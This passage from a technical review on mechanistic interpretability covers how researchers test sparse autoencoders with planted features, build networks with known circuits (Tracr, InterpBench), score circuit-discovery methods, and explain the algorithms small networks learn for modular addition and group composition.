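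Training details may also matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their Matryoshka SAEs an extra loss term for each nested group to revive unused latents, and this improved recovery, especially at low L0. Neither ranking of SAE types is a reliable guide to which type to use on a language model.

### Random baselines on real models

Real activations have no planted answer, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores could at least distinguish a fully trained SAE from a partly random one. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three baselines. The first had a fixed random decoder, and the second had a fixed random encoder. In the third, each decoder direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

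The table gives average scores for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only one latent, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

| | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
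|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A fourth score, automated interpretability, measures how well a language model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it fires. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one with the nearly random decoder scored 0.88.

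No single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every score. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained SAEs by taking the best baseline for each score. Across two models and three training runs per SAE, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The more defensible conclusion is that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE's features are correct, because partly random SAEs score close to trained ones.

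The baseline with the nearly random decoder is also less random than it sounds, and it can learn a good deal about real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. That is a strong match, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the team raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with such a feature, probing accuracy was 0.64 and the causal editing score was 0.68.

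Partly random TopK SAEs also scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on planted features was an artefact of the simple data, but this does not follow, because the Gemma comparison did not measure how many features either kind of SAE recovered.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Chanin used planted features to check the metrics directly. He trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, covering five types at seven L0 values, and calculated the true MCC and F1 of each. He then built planted versions of three metrics from SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs on language models:

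- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a concept. In the planted version, the concept is a planted feature or a logical combination of several, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098".
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most important for one concept and checks that classifiers for related concepts still work. The planted version uses four sibling features from the same tree.
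- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It then switches off the latents for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. The planted version uses two features from different trees.

A useful metric should rank the SAEs roughly in order of true quality. Chanin compared the metric's ranking with the true one using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

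| Metric | Latents used or switched off | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the ground truth best. As a control, Chanin also ran it on rare features that he expected the SAEs to have no latents for, and the correlation was weak, as it should be. The main weakness of sparse probing was that its scores saturated, with nearly every SAE scoring above 0.99 on single features although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

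TPP at its usual setting of 10 latents was unrelated to MCC and had a correlation of −0.69 with F1. SCR looked reasonable at 10 latents, but it ranked the ideal SAE, which contains the exact planted features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. At 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. The same problem appeared in training on Gemma 2 2B, where no features were planted. Both TPP and SCR at 500 latents declined as training went on.

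The planted test also has limits. The best SAE by MCC is not always the best by F1, because a higher L0 tends to lower F1 but not MCC. The results also depend on the data. When Chanin changed the firing rates or the variability of feature strengths, the correlation between SCR at 10 latents and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. These figures are rough, because he trained only five SAEs per variant. He could not test automated interpretability or causal editing this way, because both need real language.

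In one test, shuffling the decoder of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B made each latent write the wrong direction while still firing at the right times. The causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, but the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the sparse probing score at 0.86. The last two metrics depend only on when latents fire, so they cannot detect a wrong decoder. This helps explain why the random-decoder baseline, whose encoder had been trained normally, did well on probing.

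### What synthetic features leave out

All of these tests plant features as straight directions, but some features in language models may have another shape. For example, a network might represent compass bearings as points on a circle, which no single direction can capture. An SAE could cover the circle with many latents, each for a small arc, but it is unclear how to score those latents against one planted feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hope to add curved features to their benchmark and expect the scoring to be difficult.

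Even for straight features, the right settings are unknown, and real activations may have properties that nobody has thought to plant.

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) studied dead latents, which are latents that never fire. SAEs with the same settings had almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2, but 72% of latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The cause was a large, nearly constant offset in some dimensions of the activations. A latent that points away from the offset gets a negative input every time, so it never fires.

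The team confirmed the cause by planting offsets of different sizes in synthetic activations. Larger offsets always produced more dead latents. Offset size also predicted the share of dead latents well across 454 layers of real models. Subtracting the average activation reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. *SynthSAEBench* would probably not have revealed the problem, because the constant vector it adds has a length of only 0.5, compared with about 28 for a typical activation.

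Failure on synthetic data counts against an SAE even though the data is unrealistic in some ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs fail even when every feature is a straight direction by construction, and argue that such SAEs have "little hope on real LLMs". They are replying to the common defence that SAEs perform badly on language models because the models' features may not be straight directions.

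This reply is convincing only if the planted data is no harder than real activations. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But their planted features are also far more crowded than those of *SynthSAEBench*, whose crowding matches the estimate for Gemma 2 2B with a billion features. An SAE that fails on their data might therefore still work on a real model. Failures on *SynthSAEBench* are stronger evidence that SAEs would also fail on real models.

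## How can a network be built so that its algorithm is known?

Researchers can use planted features to test whether a method finds what a network represents, but to test whether it finds how the network computes, they need a network whose algorithm they already know. They can write the weights themselves or train the network to follow a known program step by step.

### Compiling a program into weights

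*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results to it, so later layers can use earlier results. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process each token separately.

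Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a small language designed around attention and MLP layers. An operation on single tokens becomes an MLP layer. To combine several tokens, a program selects which ones to use and averages a value over them, and this operation becomes an attention head.

The following program calculates, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
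prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every x with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each token, that token and all the ones before it. The third averages the marks over the selected tokens. With the input "x a c x", the program produces these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
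| Tokens selected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first traces which operations depend on which and works out every value that each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an MLP or attention block from a hand-built library and assigns the blocks to layers. Finally, it gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and fills in the weights. To make an attention head take a plain average, Tracr multiplies the head's attention scores by 100. The selected tokens then get almost exactly equal shares of the attention, and the others get almost none.

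The compiled network has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but the first attention layer and the second MLP layer do nothing. The first MLP layer reads the tokens and writes is_x. The second attention layer uses the token positions to select the earlier tokens, averages is_x over them and writes the result as frac_prevs, which is the network's output.

Counting the input, the four layers and the output as nodes, and letting each node read from all earlier ones, there are 15 possible connections, or edges. The true circuit has four:

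- from the input to the first MLP layer, carrying the tokens
- from the input to the second attention layer, carrying the positions
- from the first MLP layer to the second attention layer, carrying is_x
- from the second attention layer to the output, carrying frac_prevs

### Why compiled networks are unlike trained ones

Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. Each variable keeps its own dimensions through the whole network, even if only one layer uses it, so there is no superposition. In the running-fraction network, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input and only two hold computed values. The variables also line up with the axes of the space, so a person could follow the algorithm by looking at the activations. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar".

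The team tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving all the other weights fixed. The network that computed a running fraction worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and some of its variables came to overlap. A network that sorted numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original used one dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. The program no longer described the compressed network exactly, even though the team had trained that network to match the original layer by layer.

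### Training a network to follow a program

Interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, constrains the internal steps more strongly. The experimenter assigns each variable in the program to particular components of the network. During training, the experimenter runs the program on one input but gives a variable the value it would have on another input. The experimenter also runs the network on the first input, replacing the activations of the assigned components with those from the second input. The training loss penalises any difference between the program's output and the network's.

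The name-completion circuit in *InterpBench* shows why this is demanding. For "Alice and Bob went out, and Bob gave the keys to", one component finds the position where the repeated name first appears, another copies the name at that position, and a third favours every name except that one. If an experimenter swaps in the position from "Carol and Dan went out, and Carol gave the keys to", where the repeated name comes first, the program copies the first name in the original sentence, favours every name except "Alice", and answers "Bob". That answer is wrong for the original sentence and does not appear in the other one, so a network is unlikely to produce it unless it passes the position along as the program does.

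If P is the program, N the network, b the original input and s the other input, the loss is

L_swap = Loss(P(b; V ← s), N(b; C ← s))

Here V is a variable, C is the set of components assigned to it, and "← s" means that those components take the values they would have on s. The loss is cross-entropy for tasks with a fixed set of answers and squared error for numerical tasks.

A network can satisfy this perfectly while other components still affect its output. Suppose the program returns 3x + 2 and the network adds up three components: 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first belongs to the planted circuit. The network's output is always right, and swapping the first component has exactly the effect that the program implies. But swapping the second component also changes the output, because the third no longer cancels it.

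Gupta and colleagues closed this gap with a stricter version of the training, which adds a second loss:

L_strict = Loss(y, N(b; U ← s))

U is a component outside the circuit, and y is the correct answer for b. The strictness loss penalizes the network if swapping U changes the answer. A third loss, Loss(y, N(b)), rewards correct answers when nothing is swapped. The team gave the first and third losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

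Most of the *InterpBench* networks learned programs that Tracr had compiled. The compiled networks usually had one or two attention heads per layer. Gupta and colleagues gave the new networks up to four, so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. For the 69 networks they added later, they swapped a random half of the outside components at once. This discourages backups, in which one outside component takes over when another is disturbed.

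### Is the planted circuit really there?

Gupta and colleagues swapped the components of 17 trained networks one at a time and counted how often the output changed. In 11 of the networks, swapping any component of the circuit changed nearly every output. Swapping a component outside the circuits never changed more than 9% of outputs. In networks trained without the strictness loss, many components outside the circuit had large effects.

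The networks were trained on swaps, so other interventions are a fairer check. Replacing one component's activations with their average gave similar results, but setting them to zero did not. In a network that compares opening and closing brackets, zeroing the typical component outside the circuit changed 75% of outputs. One likely reason is that such a component can add a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Swapping or averaging preserves this constant, but zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be "entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

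Replacing all the components outside the circuit at once changed the networks' outputs more than replacing them separately. In the trained version of the running-fraction program, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages left almost no outputs within 0.05 of the original. About 84% were within 0.25, but that is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Components that are harmless to replace separately can therefore matter together, although replacing so much of any network may also push it into states it doesn't normally enter.

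The edges are less certain than the components because the training swaps whole components and never tests edges individually. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused these networks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* and found that copying only the listed edges could leave out contributions from the planted components, so they kept every outgoing edge of each planted component.

### Scoring a discovered circuit

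Automatic circuit discovery, or ACDC, works backwards from a network's output. For each edge, ACDC replaces the signal the edge carries with the signal from another input and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC deletes the edge. This takes at least one run of the network per edge, which is slow for a large model.

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge at once. It runs the network on both inputs, takes the difference between the two signals on each edge, and multiplies it by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that signal. The estimate can be badly wrong if the output's response to the signal is curved or stepped rather than linear. A variant with integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Subnetwork probing instead trains an on-off switch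 for each component or edge, with a penalty that pushes most of the switches towards off.

Researchers score each of these methods by varying how many edges it keeps and calculating the AUROC of its answers against the planted edges. The methods treat the parts of an attention head separately, but *InterpBench* plants only whole heads, so Gupta and colleagues count a head as found if the method's answer includes any part of it.

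The compiled running-fraction network shows that even a flawless search can miss an edge. The edge from the input to the second attention layer carries the positions, which are the same for every input of the same length. Swapping them between such inputs changes nothing, so ACDC would rank this edge level with the 11 false ones. The other three true edges rank above all 11, so with each tie counted as half, the AUROC is (33 + 5.5) ÷ 44, or 0.875. Zeroing the positions would reveal the edge, but zeroing also made the *InterpBench* circuits look incomplete.

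Gupta and colleagues compared the methods on 16 networks, and ACDC did best overall. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score from plain attribution patching 91% of the time and from component-level subnetwork probing 74% of the time, but only 56% of the time for integrated gradients and 54% for edge-level subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

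The team found no statistically significant difference between integrated gradients and ACDC, and concluded that integrated gradients are as good. Sixteen networks are too few to support that conclusion, but any gap is probably small. On one network, which checks whether a word's length is odd or even, every method except plain attribution patching beat ACDC.

Circuits were usually easier to find in compiled networks than in trained ones with the same program. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC's AUROC was at least as high on the compiled network as on the trained one in almost every case for components, and in all but five cases for edges. A high score on a compiled network may therefore overstate how well a method will do even on a small trained one.

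Researchers have since used *InterpBench* to test faster methods. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a regression that sets most of the connections to zero. Their method needs no swaps or gradients, yet it recovered circuits about as accurately as integrated gradients on 16 planted tasks and the name-completion task, and took less time. However, the networks may favour this approach, because strict training tends to make components outside the circuit constant, which leaves little unrelated variation to distort the regression. A language model has many components that vary for reasons unrelated to the task.

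### Rankings on ordinary language models

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, combines a planted network from *InterpBench* with four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The ordinary models complete names, do arithmetic and answer multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows their true circuits, so MIB scores a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when the signals outside it come from another input. This property is called faithfulness:

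f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

Here m measures the preference for the correct answer over the answer to the other input. MIB calculates f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. One summary score, the circuit-model distance, measures how far f is from 1 across these sizes, so 0 is best. Another, the circuit performance ratio, measures the area under f, so higher is better.

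*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on both kinds of model. The last column below averages the distances over 11 pairings of an ordinary model with a task.

| Method | AUROC on the planted network | Average distance on ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching, average signals | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Attribution patching, swapped signals | 0.73 | 0.08 |
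| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.09 |

Every method is far better than random on both tests, but the rankings differ. Integrated gradients over inputs have the lowest AUROC of the four methods and the best distance. Attribution patching with average signals does well on the planted network and worst on the ordinary ones, perhaps because the distance score itself uses swapped signals. There is only one planted network, so the differences in AUROC could also be peculiar to it. Gupta and colleagues found integrated gradients clearly better than plain attribution patching on their 16 networks, but here one version of integrated gradients is slightly worse.

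Three teams submitted eight new circuit methods to the shared task. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods, and another removed edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Arad and colleagues found that the new methods generally matched or beat the strongest older ones on ordinary models. None of the new methods has a score on the planted network, so it is unclear whether they find circuits closer to the true one or only more faithful circuits.

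The choice of summary score also affects which method looks better. On the name task in GPT-2, the averaging method raised the performance ratio from 1.85 to 2.43, but a ratio above 1 means that the circuits prefer the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with an earlier one, MAttr, on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher performance ratio, mostly because its circuits overshot 1. When 1 minus the distance was summed over the 12 combinations, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr 1.0.

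The wrong circuit can also score higher on faithfulness. Geng and colleagues ran four discovery methods and compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They checked whether the more faithful circuit, the one whose output probabilities were closer to the full model's, also matched more of the model's answers on new prompts. With swapped signals, the more faithful circuit matched fewer answers in 8.7% of pairs on ten *InterpBench* networks and 18.0% on four tasks in ordinary language models. With zeros instead, the figures rose to 28.9% and 41.2%. In separate tests with deliberately altered circuits, an altered circuit sometimes scored higher than the planted one.

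The team traced many of these errors to the replaced signals, which change the conditions in which a circuit operates. For 100 of the wrong preferences, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits, and 96 of the preferences reversed. With swapped signals, though, the wrong choice usually lowered agreement only slightly, by less than two percentage points on average for each method.

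A circuit can also differ from the planted one and still agree with the full network more often than the planted one does. On a network that reverses a sequence, the planted circuit agreed with the full network 97.8% of the time, while the circuits from all four methods averaged between 98.5% and 100%. A test on ordinary models could not reveal this, because they have no planted circuit to compare against.

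### Is a network trained to follow a program realistic?

A network forced to follow a program may still differ from a naturally trained one. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same tasks without constraining how they solved them. On the running-fraction task, they compared the distributions of weights in one layer, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The compiled network was 6.87 from the ordinary one and the strictly trained network 0.16. They also deleted the components that ACDC rejected and measured the loss of accuracy. Over five tasks, the results for strictly trained networks correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones.

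Networks trained without the strictness loss were slightly closer still, at 0.12 and 0.86. The differences are too small to prove much, but they suggest a trade-off, because ordinary training does nothing to stop other components from contributing to the answer.

The difference from GPT-2 is larger. Swapping a typical component changed about 1% of outputs in GPT-2's published circuit for the name task and 99% in the planted version. This is partly because each planted step has a whole layer to itself. Even so, a method that can find only large, concentrated effects could do well on the planted network and miss most of the circuit in GPT-2.

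Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks will not work on large language models. This is reasonable when the failure doesn't come from how they planted the circuit. But plain attribution patching may have failed because the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly a result of training them until every swap gave the right answer. An ordinary model may not have this problem.

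Larger planted networks would answer some of these objections, but they are hard to build. Rohan Gupta, who worked on one benchmark of planted networks, later wrote on a web page about it, "Was this useful? Not really. Things don't scale." The training has to control every component, and the number of combinations to swap grows exponentially with the number of components. Training a network freely on a task with a known solution is much easier, but the network may learn a different one.

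## If the task has a known solution, is the network's algorithm known?

When researchers train a network on an algorithmic task such as arithmetic, they can check every answer it gives and still not know which algorithm it uses. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs and usually ignores the steps in between, and different steps can produce the same output. For example, one person might add 27 and 38 by carrying digits, while another adds 40 to 27 and subtracts 2.

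Compiled and constrained networks come with a known algorithm. For a freely trained network, researchers have to work out the algorithm before they can use it to score other methods, and they may get it wrong.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as the hours on a clock do. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network quickly memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. It started to answer unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

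The team then worked out what the trained network does. It places each number on a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and a full turn changes nothing, which takes care of the wrapping. The attention and MLP layers combine the angles with the identity

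cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. The last step gives each possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over a few frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

A smaller example shows why the network needs several frequencies. Modulo 7, 3 + 5 = 8, which wraps around to 1. The possible answers get these scores:

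| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

With only k = 1, the correct answer beats its neighbours by 0.377. Modulo 113, the margin would be about 0.0015, so a little noise could change the answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

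The formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a network's computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. The MLP layer affects the scores through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

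This is strong evidence about one network, and the team found broadly similar results with other depths and moduli.

### The clock and the pizza

A small change to the architecture can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had constant attention, so it could not adjust how much weight each number received. Both learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

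The standard transformer used the method described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It requires multiplying cosines and sines, which attention makes possible. The constant-attention network instead took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the midpoint. The team called this method the pizza because these lines divide the disc into slices.

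For one frequency, the two methods give an answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For example, 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. With k = 1, a clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for all four pairs, whereas a pizza gives it 1, 0.901, 0.623 and 0.223. The pizza is weakest when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies. Accuracy fell to 32.8% when only one circle was kept, and was 91.4% with three.

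When circles were tested one at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might have attributed the unexplained quarter to noise.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. Networks with stronger attention learned the clock algorithm and those with weaker attention learned the pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock. Some networks seemed to use a mixture of the two.

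Many networks used neither method. Of the transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers met the team's strict test for circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the team did not explain their algorithms. These figures suggest that the circle depends heavily on the training set-up, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it "a robust empirical regularity" of studies of modular addition.

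Researchers also disagree about how different the clock and pizza algorithms are. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both approximate the map from a pair of angles to their sum and differ only in the intermediate steps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also looks for a common algorithm, but notes that earlier studies found one-layer MLPs using every available frequency and one-layer transformers using far fewer.

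Both positions can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail, but whoever scores a method has to choose a level. "It adds angles" correctly describes both networks, while "it multiplies cosines" correctly describes only the clock.

### Three accounts of one task

Different networks learned different algorithms for modular addition. For the group operations mentioned at the start, researchers instead gave conflicting accounts of the same kind of network. The task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects and name the single rearrangement that has the same effect. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 possible questions. The rearrangements form what mathematicians call a group, and the task is an example of group composition.

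*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers). Multiplying two of these matrices corresponds to doing one rearrangement after the other. In this account, the hidden layer multiplies the two input matrices. The output layer then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is largest when the candidate is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. The modular addition algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

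Two patterns predicted by this account explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and removing the remaining 15% did not change the loss. Removing the main matrix product from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, far worse than guessing. Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of sets, so the details of one network would not apply to another.

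*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same architecture and task and found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number. The paper proposed that most neurons help answer simple questions, such as whether the object in place 5 ends up in place 1. Suppose the first rearrangement moves that object to place 2, which contributes −2 to the neuron. If the second rearrangement moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1, it contributes +2, and the total is zero. If it instead moves the object in place 4 to place 1, it contributes −2, and the total is −4. A total of zero therefore means "yes". The answers to all 25 questions of this kind together identify the full rearrangement.

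The name "coset" refers to a set of rearrangements that give a neuron the same value. Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on rearrangements of five objects. In 126 of the networks, removing the neurons that did not fit their coset account left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of the contributions from one of the two rearrangements reduced accuracy to 0%, because the values no longer cancelled, while reversing the sign for both left it at 100%. They argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication was equally consistent with the coset account.

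*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both teams had found real properties of individual neurons but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account left out how the hidden layer carries out the multiplication, and the coset account allowed many values for the weights, only some of which would solve the task.

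In their account, each neuron uses a pair of vectors from a small set, and the matrices only rearrange the vectors within that set. For the matrices that networks learned most often, apart from the single-number ones, the set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A complete circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair, or 25 neurons. This explains why networks in the matrix study learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix more often than another, which needs at least ten vectors and so at least 100 neurons.

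Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset account, and the results were in the same direction as before. A successful intervention may be just as consistent with a rival explanation, although a failed one can be strong evidence against the explanation being tested.

### Counting the explanations that pass

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can single out one set of values for its parameters. Méloux and colleagues ask whether the usual tests can similarly single out one explanation of a network. The tests did not do so for the small XOR network, which had 85 perfect circuits.

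The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where a candidate algorithm passed every swap test from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such place. Choosing the simplest explanation often left several that were equally simple.

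The team trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not count every circuit in it, so they searched only its last few layers and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output.

These counts include some fairly minor differences, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places in the network as two incompatible explanations. But some of the competing explanations are different algorithms. If a benchmark picked one of the 85 perfect circuits as the correct answer, it would give a lower score to a method that found any of the others. Even when a planted algorithm passes every swap test, another algorithm may pass them all too.

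### Proofs as a check on explanations

Simple tasks have practical advantages even when the network's algorithm is unknown. Researchers can generate perfectly labelled data, train hundreds of networks with little compute and, if there are few possible inputs, test a network on every one. They can also try to turn an explanation of the network into a proof about it.

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. It works in four steps:

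1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates how far the idealised network's score for the correct answer is above its score for any wrong answer.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts an input as proved correct if the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3.

A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because a poor match between the two networks raises the limit in step 3. A good explanation also saves work. In Wu and colleagues' account, the idealised network treats all inputs alike, so a single run gives its lead on every input.

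They tested 100 networks trained on five objects. Running every input gave the exact accuracy, 100%, in an average of 2.20 seconds. The program based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either.

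Wu and colleagues inspected the 100 networks and found that 45 did not match the explanation, for example because some of the 25 pairs had no neuron. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so checking for those properties would not have distinguished the 45 from the 55.

A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation. Researchers have to decide how to translate the explanation into a program, and a poor translation of a good explanation can produce a low guarantee. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation only if the program is faster than testing every input, since testing every input requires no understanding of the network. The XOR networks have only four inputs (ignoring the noise added in training), so no explanation could save much work, and a proof could hardly help to choose between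 the 85 circuits.

### Tiny networks that nobody has explained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks, as a challenge. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

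ARC judges an explanation by whether it can be used to predict the network's accuracy from the weights, a standard that can be applied without knowing the true algorithm. For the same amount of computation, a good explanation should give an estimate as accurate as the one obtained by running the network on random inputs and counting the errors.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
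|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | over 99.99% | complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | partial |

The second largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network subtracts a multiple of one number from a multiple of the other, and the multiples depend on which of six regions the input falls in. The weights guarantee the correct answer in four regions. In the other two, the multiples should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong when the two numbers are almost the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of inputs for the same precision.

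For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately, and its estimate was about as efficient as random testing.

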